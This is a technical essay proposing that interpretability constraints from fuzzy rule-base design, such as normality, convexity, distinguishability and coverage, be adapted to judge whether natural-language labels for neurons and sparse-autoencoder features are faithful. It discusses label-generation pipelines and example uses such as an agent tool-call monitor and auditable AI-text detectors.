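# Criteria for judging whether natural-language labels for learned features are faithful

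## Learned features, their labels and what a label claims

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "legal and formal language", that researchers attach to a single number inside a neural network. The number rises and falls as the network processes text, and the label should describe what makes it rise. Language models usually write these labels because a large network has far too many such numbers for people to examine one at a time. Auditors and safety researchers then work from the labels instead of the numbers, so a wrong label can mislead them without their noticing.

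Engineers who designed fuzzy rule bases had already faced a similar problem. These control and decision systems use rules written in everyday words such as "warm" or "fast", each represented by a mathematical set. The designers had to decide when a word fits its set well enough for people to trust the rule, and they developed constraints for that purpose. Later sections adapt those constraints to learned features. A search found no published work that does this, so the adaptation is a new proposal.

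### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Each layer contains simple units called neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit that, for each token, combines the numbers that reach it, applies a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that the neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the token's vector. The activation therefore also sets the size of the neuron's effect on later layers, but knowing which texts produce a high activation is not enough to determine what that effect is.

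Early interpretability researchers found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but also polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. The most famous, which Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) revisits, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field looked for a better one.

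The replacement was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the vector at some layer for some token, the SAE approximates it as

$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m .$$

The dictionary's directions $d_i$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every input. The weights $z_i$ change from token to token, and nearly all are zero for any given token. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing $h$ closely and penalises it for using many nonzero weights. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs, some with 131,000 directions, in which fewer than 60 weights were nonzero at a time. Like a neuron's output, each weight $z_i$ is a number attached to a token, so it is also an activation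 and can be given a label.

Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, but the training objective does not require this. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a close reconstruction does not show that the dictionary is unique, and that concepts that often occur together can support quite different decompositions of the same vectors. Some researchers therefore call the $z_i$ "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself represents, as does the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

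The case against neurons has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. Whichever side is right, both label single numbers with short phrases, and those labels can be wrong in the same ways. "Feature" therefore means any such labelled number here, whether it is the output of a neuron or of an SAE unit.

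### How a feature gets its label

Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a public set of SAEs for one small model, includes single-layer dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a dictionary of 16 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4. At five minutes a feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to label a million features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that having a language model do this would cost $200.

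Their pipeline has the shape that most others share. First they ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. Next they gave a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and asked it for a description. Last, a language model in the role of scorer received the description together with other passages and had to predict which of them activate the feature. If the predictions are good, the label carries real information about the feature. (How to turn them into a score is a matter for the section on agreement.)

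In one of their worked examples, a feature activates in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". Given that description and five new snippets, the scorer picked out the three that were about going back, the term "regression", and game species being driven somewhere. It rejected the other two, which were about a baritone and students.

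A label depends heavily on the examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples tend to produce specific labels that fit those examples but miss the rest of the feature's range. Examples drawn evenly from all levels of activation can produce labels so general that they are almost meaningless. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to reveal patterns that span more text. For some features, the explainer has no examples at all. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, that share fell to 1%, so a feature that looks dead may activate on different text.

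### Three claims behind one word

Suppose an explainer labels a feature with the single word "sentiment". Lamsiyah and colleagues use this example to distinguish three things people may take such a label to mean. The feature may predict sentiment by activating on text that expresses it. It may be useful for steering, so that raising it by hand makes the model's output more positive or more negative. Or it may be part of how the model itself determines sentiment. Readers can't tell from one word which of these the label's author meant, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

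The pipeline above concerns prediction. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that explainers usually work from the inputs that activate a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a handful of selected activating examples as weak support for a predictive claim. Correct predictions on unseen passages, both activating and non-activating, are better evidence. The best evidence comes from tests on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble what the label describes but don't fit it, along with a check that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For the label "sentiment", a hard negative might be a neutral dictionary entry for "delightful".

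Steering means setting a feature's activation by hand and watching the output. The survey recommends that such a test include a comparison with other ways of steering and a check for side effects, since a few successful examples prove little. In practice, a label can describe a feature's effect on the output without predicting which inputs activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that, when active, makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. The feature activates when a word about reputation is likely to come next, a pattern that is much easier to spot in the output than in the inputs.

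The claim about the model's own judgement is the hardest to support, and a successful intervention is not enough to establish it. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a toy model that represents each input as three numbers, based on an argument that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. Their input A can stand for a positive review and input B for a negative one. The model represents A as $(2, 0, 1)$ and B as $(0, 0, 0)$, and its output is the second number plus the third, so A gives 1 and B gives 0. The first number differs between the reviews, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the output but is zero for both reviews, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

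A feature's direction might mix the first two numbers equally. Its activation is then high on A and zero on B, so the label "positive sentiment" predicts it perfectly. Copying its value from A into B changes B to $(1, 1, 0)$ and produces an output of 1, the same as for the positive review. The label therefore passes both of the usual tests, prediction and intervention. But the third number, which the model uses to tell the two reviews apart, did not change. The intervention moved information from a number the model ignores into one that is normally idle, which created a path to the output that did not exist before.

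This example illustrates a logical gap. It is not a finding about trained SAEs and does not show how often real features behave this way. The gap also runs in the other direction. If a model computes sentiment along two redundant routes, switching off a feature on one route may change nothing, even though the model uses that feature.

### Faithful labels and plausible ones

A label is faithful if what it claims about the feature is true. It is plausible if a reader who sees it, perhaps next to a few examples, finds it convincing. The pipeline produces plausible labels easily, because the explainer writes a phrase to fit the passages it is given, and a person who looks at the same passages will naturally agree that it fits. That agreement does not show what the feature does on the rest of the corpus. The explainer also returns a description for features that have no simple one. Paulo and colleagues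 expect such cases and rely on the scorer to expose them.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which seems right. Whether the description is faithful then depends on what it claims. In the toy model, "positive sentiment" is faithful as an account of when the feature activates, but not of how the model decides.

Unfaithful labels have a few common faults. A label may be too broad, covering inputs that do not activate the feature, or too narrow, leaving out inputs that do. For a feature that activates only on words for going back, "movement" would be too broad and "retreating armies" too narrow. A label may also name only one of the several concepts a feature responds to, as "cat faces" would for the neuron that also responded to cars. Rewording does not help much in that case, because a short phrase broad enough for both cats and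 cars will also cover many other things. Finally, a label may describe other features equally well, so a reader cannot learn from it what distinguishes this one.

Finally, a label may leave out the feature's effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John", whether the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention John.

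### What people do with labels

A study from the bank Barclays shows how much can depend on feature labels. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can call outside tools. Before each step, the monitor passes the model's internal activations through an SAE and feeds the resulting features to two simple classifiers. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts how risky the tool call would be.

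Tatsat and Shater also trained the same classifiers on the raw activations, without an SAE, and these did better on held-out data. For GPT-OSS 20B, accuracy on whether a tool was needed was 81.8% with raw activations and 75.3% with the SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 81.0% and 71.4%. They kept the SAE version anyway, chiefly because an auditor can trace a warning to particular features and read their labels.

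All five of the features they list for Gemma's risk classifier have labels about passwords, logins or accounts, and they infer from this that the classifier picks up cues about the consequences of an action and does not rely on tool names alone. This inference depends on the labels being accurate. It is also weaker for GPT-OSS, where one label in five concerns passwords and another reads "motivation / overcoming challenges". One GPT-OSS feature appears in the lists for both classifiers, labelled "legal and formal language" under tool need and "legal / formal policy language" under risk. The difference is small, but an auditor looking for signs of risk would probably give more weight to the second label.

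Tatsat and Shater had a language model write the labels from each feature's top-activating examples, then checked them against the strongest activating contexts, which are much the same evidence. They acknowledge this and call the labels "brief interpretability anchors". They also tested the features themselves by setting the ten most important to zero, which reversed four of ten tool-need decisions for GPT-OSS. This is decent evidence, from a small sample, that the classifier depends on those ten features. It isn't evidence that the labels are accurate, because the result would have been the same whatever the labels were. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the features when it decides to call a tool, which Tatsat and Shater say would require interventions while the model is generating text.

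Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, test feature labels before using them. Their system flags text written by AI, and they want a teacher or reviewer to be able to see why it flagged a particular essay. They have a scorer try each label on 50 documents, discard every feature whose label scores below a threshold, and train the final classifier on the rest. The score measures only how well a label describes when its feature activates. That is the relevant test here because the verdict is a weighted sum of the features' activations, so explaining it does not require showing how the underlying language model uses them. The score still needs to catch labels that are too broad, too narrow or shared with other features, because the person contesting the verdict will see only the labels.

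## What fuzzy rule design requires of a word attached to a set

Reading a fuzzy rule is much like reading a feature label. The reader sees a word, such as "low" for a temperature, but not the mathematical set the system computes with.

### Fuzzy sets, linguistic variables and rules

A fuzzy set, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, contains a thing to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the example of the set of old people in a group. Some people in the group clearly belong to the set, some clearly don't, and others belong partly. The membership function of a fuzzy set $A$ gives the degree $A(x)$ to which each thing $x$ belongs.

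Take room temperature on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees, with three triangular sets that peak at 0, 15 and 30:

$$\text{LOW}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{x}{15}\right)$$

$$\text{MEDIUM}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{|x-15|}{15}\right)$$

$$\text{HIGH}(x) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{30-x}{15}\right)$$

At 0 degrees the temperature is fully LOW. At 5 degrees it is LOW to degree 2/3 and MEDIUM to degree 1/3, and at 7.5 degrees it is LOW and MEDIUM to degree 0.5 each.

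Temperature, treated this way, is a linguistic variable. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, follow Zadeh in giving such a variable five parts: a name, a range of values, a set of terms, a grammar that generates the terms, and a mapping $S$ that assigns each term a fuzzy set. Besides the three single words, the grammar might generate phrases such as "at least MEDIUM" or "LOW or MEDIUM", and $S$ must then assign each phrase a fuzzy set too.

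Rules connect variables. A simple heater might have three:

- IF temperature is LOW THEN power is 100.
- IF temperature is MEDIUM THEN power is 40.
- IF temperature is HIGH THEN power is 0.

Each rule fires with a strength equal to the degree to which its condition holds. If rule $q$ has strength $w_q(x)$ and conclusion $\theta_q$, the output is the weighted average

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_q w_q(x)\,\theta_q}{\sum_q w_q(x)} .$$

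At 5 degrees the heater therefore runs at $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 100 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 40 = 80$. When a condition has several parts joined by AND, the designer must choose how to combine their degrees, usually by multiplying them or taking the smallest. Two parts that each hold to degree 0.5 give a strength of 0.25 with the product and 0.5 with the minimum. In Mamdani rules, which the first fuzzy controllers used, the conclusion also uses a word with its own fuzzy set, such as HIGH in "power is HIGH".

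### How learned rules lost their meaning

Until about 1990, experts mostly wrote the rules by hand and chose sets to match what they meant by the words. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar write in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that researchers in that period assumed fuzzy systems were inherently interpretable and published little about it. In the 1990s, researchers turned to algorithms that learned sets and rules from data, because expert knowledge was not enough for complex systems. Accuracy improved, and the rules still had the form IF temperature is LOW, but the algorithms chose the sets behind the words to reduce prediction error.

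Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008), in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, describe a learning method that starts by building one rule from every item in the training data. For each variable, it creates one bell-shaped set around each distinct value. It then keeps the rules that best explain the output. The method predicts well, but in a partition built from 106 data items, many of the sets nearly coincide. If one set peaks at 14.8 degrees and another at 15.1, there are no two ordinary words that would distinguish them.

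Tuning can also push the sets out of order. Bodenhofer and Bauer show a case in which the sets for "small", "medium" and "large" no longer stand in that order along the scale, and complain that similar pictures appear in "an enormous number of papers". The training error depends on the shapes and positions of the sets and on the rules' conclusions, but not on the words, so minimising it does not necessarily keep "medium" between "small" and "large".

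Bodenhofer and Bauer hold that a fuzzy system whose words no longer fit their sets has lost its whole advantage over a neural network. It may even be worse than a neural network, since readers can mistake its words for accurate statements about temperature, but are unlikely to read a network's raw numbers that way.

### Cointension and the comprehensibility postulate

In principle, a designer can attach any word to any set, as long as the same word always gets the same set. The heater would run the same if its terms were T1, T2 and T3. But a reader already has a concept of low temperature and will draw inferences from it. Alonso and colleagues therefore see the essence of interpretability as what Zadeh named cointension, which means that the reader's concept and the fuzzy set sharing a word should refer to similar classes of objects. LOW is cointensive for a reader whose idea of a low room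 temperature fits 0 degrees fully, 5 degrees fairly well and 20 degrees not at all.

Some writers use the term differently. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, define cointension as closeness between the input–output behaviour of a model and that of the thing it models. This sense is closer to accuracy. A heater model could reproduce a real heater's behaviour perfectly and still use "low" for what everyone else calls warm, so what matters for labels is the relation between word and set.

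Alonso and colleagues use the comprehensibility postulate to extend cointension from single words to whole models. Michalski (1983) formulated the postulate for machine learning in general in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*. It requires the results of learning to be symbolic descriptions, "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce". Each part of a description should be comprehensible as a single chunk of information that a person can put directly into natural language. Alonso and colleagues conclude that purely numerical methods such as neural networks do not meet the postulate unless someone processes the results afterwards to make them interpretable. Feature labelling attempts roughly this kind of processing.

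The postulate's two adverbs correspond to a distinction made throughout the field. Readability is structural and depends on how many rules there are, how long they are, and whether a person can hold them in short-term memory. Comprehensibility is semantic and depends on whether the rules mean what a reader takes them to mean. Suppose a designer swaps the words LOW and HIGH throughout the heater's rules but leaves the sets unchanged. The three short rules are as readable as before, but a reader would now wrongly conclude that the heater runs at full power when the temperature is high. A measure that only counts rules and words cannot detect this error. Gacto and colleagues found that most published work relied on such counts and that no semantic measure had gained wide acceptance.

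### What a single set must satisfy

Researchers usually make cointension workable by listing constraints that a set must meet before an ordinary word can fit it. Alonso and colleagues arrange these constraints by level, from sets to whole rule bases, and give three for single sets on a numerical scale.

Normality requires at least one value that belongs fully to the set:

$$\exists x:\ A(x) = 1 .$$

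A value with full membership in a set is a prototype, a clear example of the word. The prototypes of LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH are 0, 15 and 30 degrees. If training had flattened MEDIUM so that membership never rose above 0.6, no temperature would be a clear case of medium, and a reader could reasonably question the purpose of the word. Alonso and colleagues attribute sets that never reach full membership to a partial contradiction in the concept.

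Continuity requires the membership function to have no jumps. The reasoning is that words for perceptible qualities come from stimuli that vary smoothly, so a temperature of 14.99 degrees should not differ sharply in mediumness from one of 15.01. This argument is about perceptual concepts and is much weaker for terms such as "prime number" or "over the legal limit".

Convexity rules out gaps. For any three values in order,

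$$x < y < z \ \Rightarrow\ A(y) \ge \min\big(A(x), A(z)\big) .$$

A learned MEDIUM with full membership at 10 and 20 degrees but only 0.2 at 15 would fail this constraint, because anyone who calls both 10 and 20 medium will expect 15 to be medium too. Membership may rise and then fall along the scale, but it may not rise again. The constraint can be stated only for ordered values, since "between" has no meaning without an order.

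### What a group of terms must satisfy

The sets for all the terms of one variable form a fuzzy partition. Readers interpret each word partly by contrast with the others, so the partition as a whole has constraints beyond those on each individual set.

The terms must be few enough to remember. Alonso and colleagues cite psychological work that puts the limit at nine or fewer and say that three to five usually work well. Destercke and colleagues set the limit at about seven.

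Distinguishability requires different words to stand for clearly different sets. Some overlap is fine, and even desirable, since "low" and "medium" do shade into each other. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, list several ways to measure it, among them the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap of two sets by their union:

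$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{\int \min(A(x),B(x))\,dx}{\int \max(A(x),B(x))\,dx} .$$

LOW and MEDIUM overlap in a triangle 15 degrees wide and 0.5 high, with area 3.75. LOW has area 7.5 and MEDIUM has area 15, so their union has area $7.5 + 15 - 3.75 = 18.75$. The index is $3.75/18.75 = 0.2$, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets.

Another measure, possibility, takes only the highest point of the overlap:

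$$P(A,B) = \sup_x \min\big(A(x), B(x)\big) .$$

The possibility for LOW and MEDIUM is 0.5, at 7.5 degrees. The two measures can disagree badly when one set lies inside another. A narrow set that peaks at 15 degrees and reaches zero at 13.5 and 16.5 has an area of 1.5, all of it inside MEDIUM. Its Jaccard index with MEDIUM is only 0.1, so the sets look distinct, but their possibility is 1, the maximum, because 15 degrees is a perfect example of both. Whether the two words are distinguishable depends on whether a reader needs them to cover different ranges or to have different clear cases.

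Coverage requires every value to belong to at least one set to some minimum degree $\varepsilon$, usually 0.5:

$$\forall x\ \exists A:\ A(x) \ge \varepsilon .$$

Gacto and colleagues state a weaker version in which any membership above zero is enough. The temperature sets just meet the stricter version, because at their worst points, 7.5 and 22.5 degrees, the best available word has a membership of exactly 0.5.

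Widening the triangles improves coverage but makes the sets less distinguishable. "Reach" here is the distance from a set's peak to the point where its membership falls to zero.

| Reach of each set | Jaccard index, LOW and MEDIUM | Possibility, LOW and MEDIUM | Best membership at the worst-covered point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 degrees | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 degrees | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

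With a reach of 6 degrees, the words are perfectly distinct, but none applies at all to a temperature of 7.5. Widening the reach to 30 gives every temperature a word that fits well, but LOW and MEDIUM then share more than half of their combined area. The usual compromise is to let neighbouring sets cross at a membership of 0.5, as in the middle row.

Relation preservation requires the sets to stand in the same relations as the words. The obvious relation is order, with LOW before MEDIUM before HIGH. Alonso and colleagues also want the prototypes of some terms to fall on values with a special meaning, such as the ends of the scale or the freezing point of water, and LOW peaks at 0 degrees, which is both.

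Many designers add complementarity, which requires the memberships at each value to add up to 1, or nearly so. Destercke and colleagues impose it exactly, along with normality, and use triangular sets like the ones here. The positions of the peaks then fully define the partition, and they set those positions by clustering the data. Their algorithm can still learn where to centre "medium", but it learns a single version of the set rather than 106.

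### What rules and rule bases must satisfy

The description length of a rule is the number of statements of the form "temperature is LOW" in its condition and conclusion. "IF temperature is LOW AND humidity is HIGH THEN power is MEDIUM" has length three. Short rules are easier to read and more general, since each extra condition narrows the cases the rule covers. For the conclusion, Alonso and colleagues prefer a fuzzy set to a single number wherever a person will read the output, because a number such as 70 does not show how imprecise the knowledge behind it is.

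A rule base should be compact, with few rules. Separately, few rules should fire at once. With the temperature sets, at most two terms have nonzero membership at any value, so at most two of the heater's rules fire. A system with four inputs, three such terms for each input, and a rule for every combination has 81 rules, of which up to 16 can fire together. A reader who wants to know why the output is 70 may have to weigh 16 contributions, even if each rule is clear.

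Completeness extends coverage to rules. It requires that for every possible input, at least one rule fires with a strength above a threshold, again usually 0.5. Alonso Moral, Castiello and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems* that if every input fires some rule to a degree above zero, then every variable is also covered to a degree above zero. But once the threshold is above zero, covering every variable doesn't guarantee completeness. If the values of two variables each have a highest membership of 0.5, both variables are covered, but a rule that multiplies the two memberships fires at only 0.25.

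Destercke and colleagues measure completeness with a coverage index, $CI_\alpha$, which is the share of data items that fire at least one rule more strongly than $\alpha$. In their illustrative two-input system, the index is 99% when any firing counts and 66% when the threshold is 0.1. Bell-shaped sets make the first figure almost meaningless, because their tails never quite reach zero and every item fires every rule a little. A claim that a rule base covers the data therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

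Locality requires each rule to be mainly responsible for the output in its own region. At 15 degrees the heater's power is 40, and the rule about MEDIUM accounts for all of it. At 7.5 degrees the power is 70, the average of 100 and 40, and no single rule gives that value. Some averaging is necessary for the power to change smoothly. But if strongly firing rules overlap nearly everywhere, there is almost no region where a single rule describes what the system does.

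The logical view is the constraint closest to meaning. Fuzzy rules use AND, OR and IF, so readers will reason with them as if they were logical statements. Alonso and colleagues therefore require basic logical laws, such as modus ponens and De Morgan's laws, to hold for the rules as the system computes them. Mencar and co-authors based a test on this requirement.

### Deriving the constraints from the words

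So far the constraints rest on intuition about what a word such as "low" can mean. Bodenhofer and Bauer tried to put them on firmer ground by starting from relations between words that any speaker accepts. If $R$ is a relation among terms and $Q$ is its counterpart among fuzzy sets, their definition of interpretability is that

$$R(t_1, \dots, t_k)\ \Rightarrow\ Q\big(S(t_1), \dots, S(t_k)\big)$$

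for every such relation and all terms. Whatever holds between the words must hold between their sets.

Their example uses "small", "medium" and "large", which LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH can stand in for, along with the modifiers "at least" and "at most". They compute the modifiers from the sets:

$$\text{at least } A:\ x \mapsto \sup_{y \le x} A(y), \qquad \text{at most } A:\ x \mapsto \sup_{y \ge x} A(y) .$$

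Membership in "at least MEDIUM" equals membership in MEDIUM up to 15 degrees and stays at 1 from there on. They want to preserve relations of order and inclusion. For instance, LOW comes before MEDIUM, and MEDIUM is a special case of "at least MEDIUM". One set comes before another if its "at most" version lies inside the other's and its "at least" version contains the other's. They prove that if all the sets are normal, every relation of these two kinds holds exactly when the three basic sets are in the right order.

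This isn't enough, as they point out. Their definition of order allows ties, so all three words could have the same set and still pass. A list of true relations between words can leave out the one a reader most depends on, that the words differ.

They then add AND and OR to the grammar, which now generates 173 expressions, and require the sets to satisfy more relations. Nothing should be both LOW and at least MEDIUM. "LOW or MEDIUM" should mean the same as "at most MEDIUM". The three words together should cover every temperature, and LOW and HIGH should be the two ends of the scale. With normal sets, the variable is now interpretable if and only if the sets are in order, are convex, and have memberships that sum to 1 at every value. Designers had already been imposing these constraints by habit. The temperature sets satisfy all three.

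The proof needs particular definitions of AND and OR, known as the Łukasiewicz operations:

$$a \text{ AND } b = \max(0,\ a+b-1), \qquad a \text{ OR } b = \min(1,\ a+b) .$$

At 7.5 degrees, LOW and "at least MEDIUM" both hold to degree 0.5, so their conjunction under the Łukasiewicz AND is 0, as required. If AND took the minimum instead, the conjunction would be 0.5 and the temperature sets would fail the requirement. With minimum for AND and maximum for OR, the same requirements can hold only if every temperature belongs fully to one word and not at all to the others, so the sets would no longer be fuzzy. Bodenhofer and Bauer say they chose the Łukasiewicz operations partly because these fit partitions whose memberships sum to 1. The theorem is correct, but part of its conclusion is already assumed in the choice of operations.

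The result still has practical uses. For continuous sets, Bodenhofer and Bauer show that four transition points and two slope curves define every interpretable arrangement of three terms. The temperature sets have transition points at 0, 15, 15 and 30, with straight slopes. Three independent trapezoids would need twelve parameters, so a learning algorithm that respects the constraints has fewer parameters to search. Software can also simplify rules without checking the sets, for example by replacing "LOW or MEDIUM" with "at most MEDIUM".

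But the theorem covers only how the words relate to each other, not where they belong on the scale. If all three peaks move up by 50 degrees, on a scale that runs from 50 to 80, every condition still holds. "Low" then means 50 degrees, which might suit a boiler but would make no sense for a living room.

### Testing a rule base by its logic

A direct test of cointension would compare the sets with the concepts in a reader's head. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, accept that those concepts are hard to extract and use a narrower test. They distinguish a rule base's explicit semantics, which its parameters determine, from its implicit semantics, which the wording conveys to a reader. They argue that a reader will expect the laws of logic to hold, whatever else the wording conveys.

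The procedure treats a classifier's rules as logical propositions and simplifies them as far as logic allows, producing a new rule base that is logically equivalent to the old one. It then runs both on data. If they perform about equally well, it was safe to read the rules logically, and the classifier counts as interpretable in this respect. If performance changes, the wording suggested equivalences that do not hold in the system.

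A small invented case shows how this can happen. Let humidity have only two terms, DRY and DAMP, and take these rules:

- IF temperature is LOW AND humidity is DRY THEN class is A.
- IF temperature is LOW AND humidity is DAMP THEN class is A.
- IF temperature is MEDIUM THEN class is B.

A logical reader will merge the rules for class A into "IF temperature is LOW THEN class is A". Suppose the classifier multiplies memberships and chooses the class of the strongest rule. At 6 degrees, LOW is 0.6 and MEDIUM is 0.4. If the air is DRY and DAMP to degree 0.5 each, both original rules for A fire at 0.3 and the rule for B fires at 0.4, so the answer is B. The merged rule for A fires at 0.6, which changes the answer to A. A careful reader can therefore predict the wrong class even when all the sets are normal, convex and well separated.

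Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli applied the procedure to existing classifiers that various algorithms had learned from one benchmark dataset. Some of the classifiers failed, including ones that would count as interpretable by structural criteria, which is good evidence that those criteria are not sufficient. Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar, in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, used the same approach on classifiers that predict the course of immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a kidney disease. A related paper, *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), builds the logical requirement into the learning process and reports classifiers that are accurate, simple and consistent with that requirement.

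Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can detect that a system breaks the logic of its own wording but not that a word is attached to the wrong set. Swapping the words LOW and HIGH throughout a rule base changes neither the sets nor the performance, and the logical simplification still works exactly as before.

### Disagreement over the constraints

Mencar and Fanelli (2008), in *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation*, surveyed the interpretability constraints in the literature and reported no agreement on which to adopt, because researchers mean different things by interpretability. Alonso and colleagues add that some constraints are controversial and that their validity may depend on the application. Some constraints are yes-or-no mathematical conditions, while others hold only to a degree.

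There is also no universal index that combines them. In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González Rodríguez (2009) ran a web poll to evaluate the most common indices and got widely different answers, although they could identify some user profiles. They concluded that no fixed number would be generally accepted and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user.

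For a long time, researchers also rarely tested the constraints with readers. *Interpretability and complexity of design in the creation of fuzzy logic systems*, which reports a user study, notes that many papers had claimed, without considering how people see a system, that fewer rules make it more interpretable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025) built a tool that computes a range of criteria from the literature, then studied the criteria with users. Some criteria captured properties that made rule bases significantly more interpretable in practice, while others mattered less than expected. So the constraints are probably best treated as a list of known ways a word can fail, and each constraint needs its own justification in a new setting.

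### The constraints in current use

The work of Khaled and colleagues shows how designers apply the constraints today. They train a fuzzy system by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains neural networks, and alternate between two kinds of update. One changes the peaks and widths of the sets to improve predictions. The other moves only the peaks, to bring neighbouring sets back to a target distance from each other. It leaves the widths alone, because an algorithm free to shrink the sets could make them distinct at the expense of coverage. The distance between two sets with peaks $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and widths $\sigma_i, \sigma_j$, on inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

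$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2 + (\sigma_i - \sigma_j)^2} .$$

$D$ increases as the sets become more distinct, unlike the Jaccard index, which decreases. The target is between 0.4 and 0.5. LOW and MEDIUM would meet it with $D = 0.5$, because their peaks are half the scale apart and their widths are equal.

Khaled and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, with five rules in each system. Ordinary training left an average $D$ of between 0.08 and 0.16, while their method reached 0.50 on every dataset. On seven of the nine, $R^2$, the share of the output's variation that the model explains, changed by at most 0.02. It rose by 0.03 for daily bicycle hire and fell from 0.56 to 0.43 for aerofoil noise. Much of the loss of meaning in learned rules in the 1990s may therefore have improved accuracy very little.

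Five peaks on a scale from 0 to 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average, so the rest of the 0.50 distance must come from differences in width. But a word can't always express a difference in width. For example, the narrow set inside MEDIUM has the same peak as MEDIUM and a tenth of its reach. Using reach as the width gives $D = 0.45$, which is within the target range, even though 15 degrees is a perfect example of both sets.

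Keeping the sets distinct also conflicts with coverage as the number of rules grows, since each rule adds its own set for every input. Khaled and colleagues report that with 50 rules they could keep the sets distinct only by violating coverage or giving up semantic coherence. A dataset with 81 input variables did not cause this problem. The difficulty comes from fitting many terms onto one scale, where 50 evenly spaced peaks would be only about 0.02 apart.

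## Carrying the fuzzy constraints over to learned features

The proposal is to treat a learned feature as a fuzzy set of inputs and to judge its label by the constraints that a designer of fuzzy systems applies to a word such as LOW. Published work supports parts of this mapping, but none tests all of it.

### A feature as a fuzzy set of inputs

Benítez, Castro and Requena showed in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (1997) that one class of neural networks is equivalent to systems of fuzzy rules. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) come closer to what feature labels need in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. They give every unit of a trained network, including hidden units, a concept name and treat the concept as a fuzzy set over a finite collection of inputs. An input's membership is the unit's output. But Giordano and Theseider Dupré use placeholder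 names such as $C_1$ and $C_2$, and they remark that the meaning of hidden units is "usually unknown". They wanted to check logical statements about a network, such as whether typical members of one concept also belong to another, which is a different question from whether an English word fits the set.

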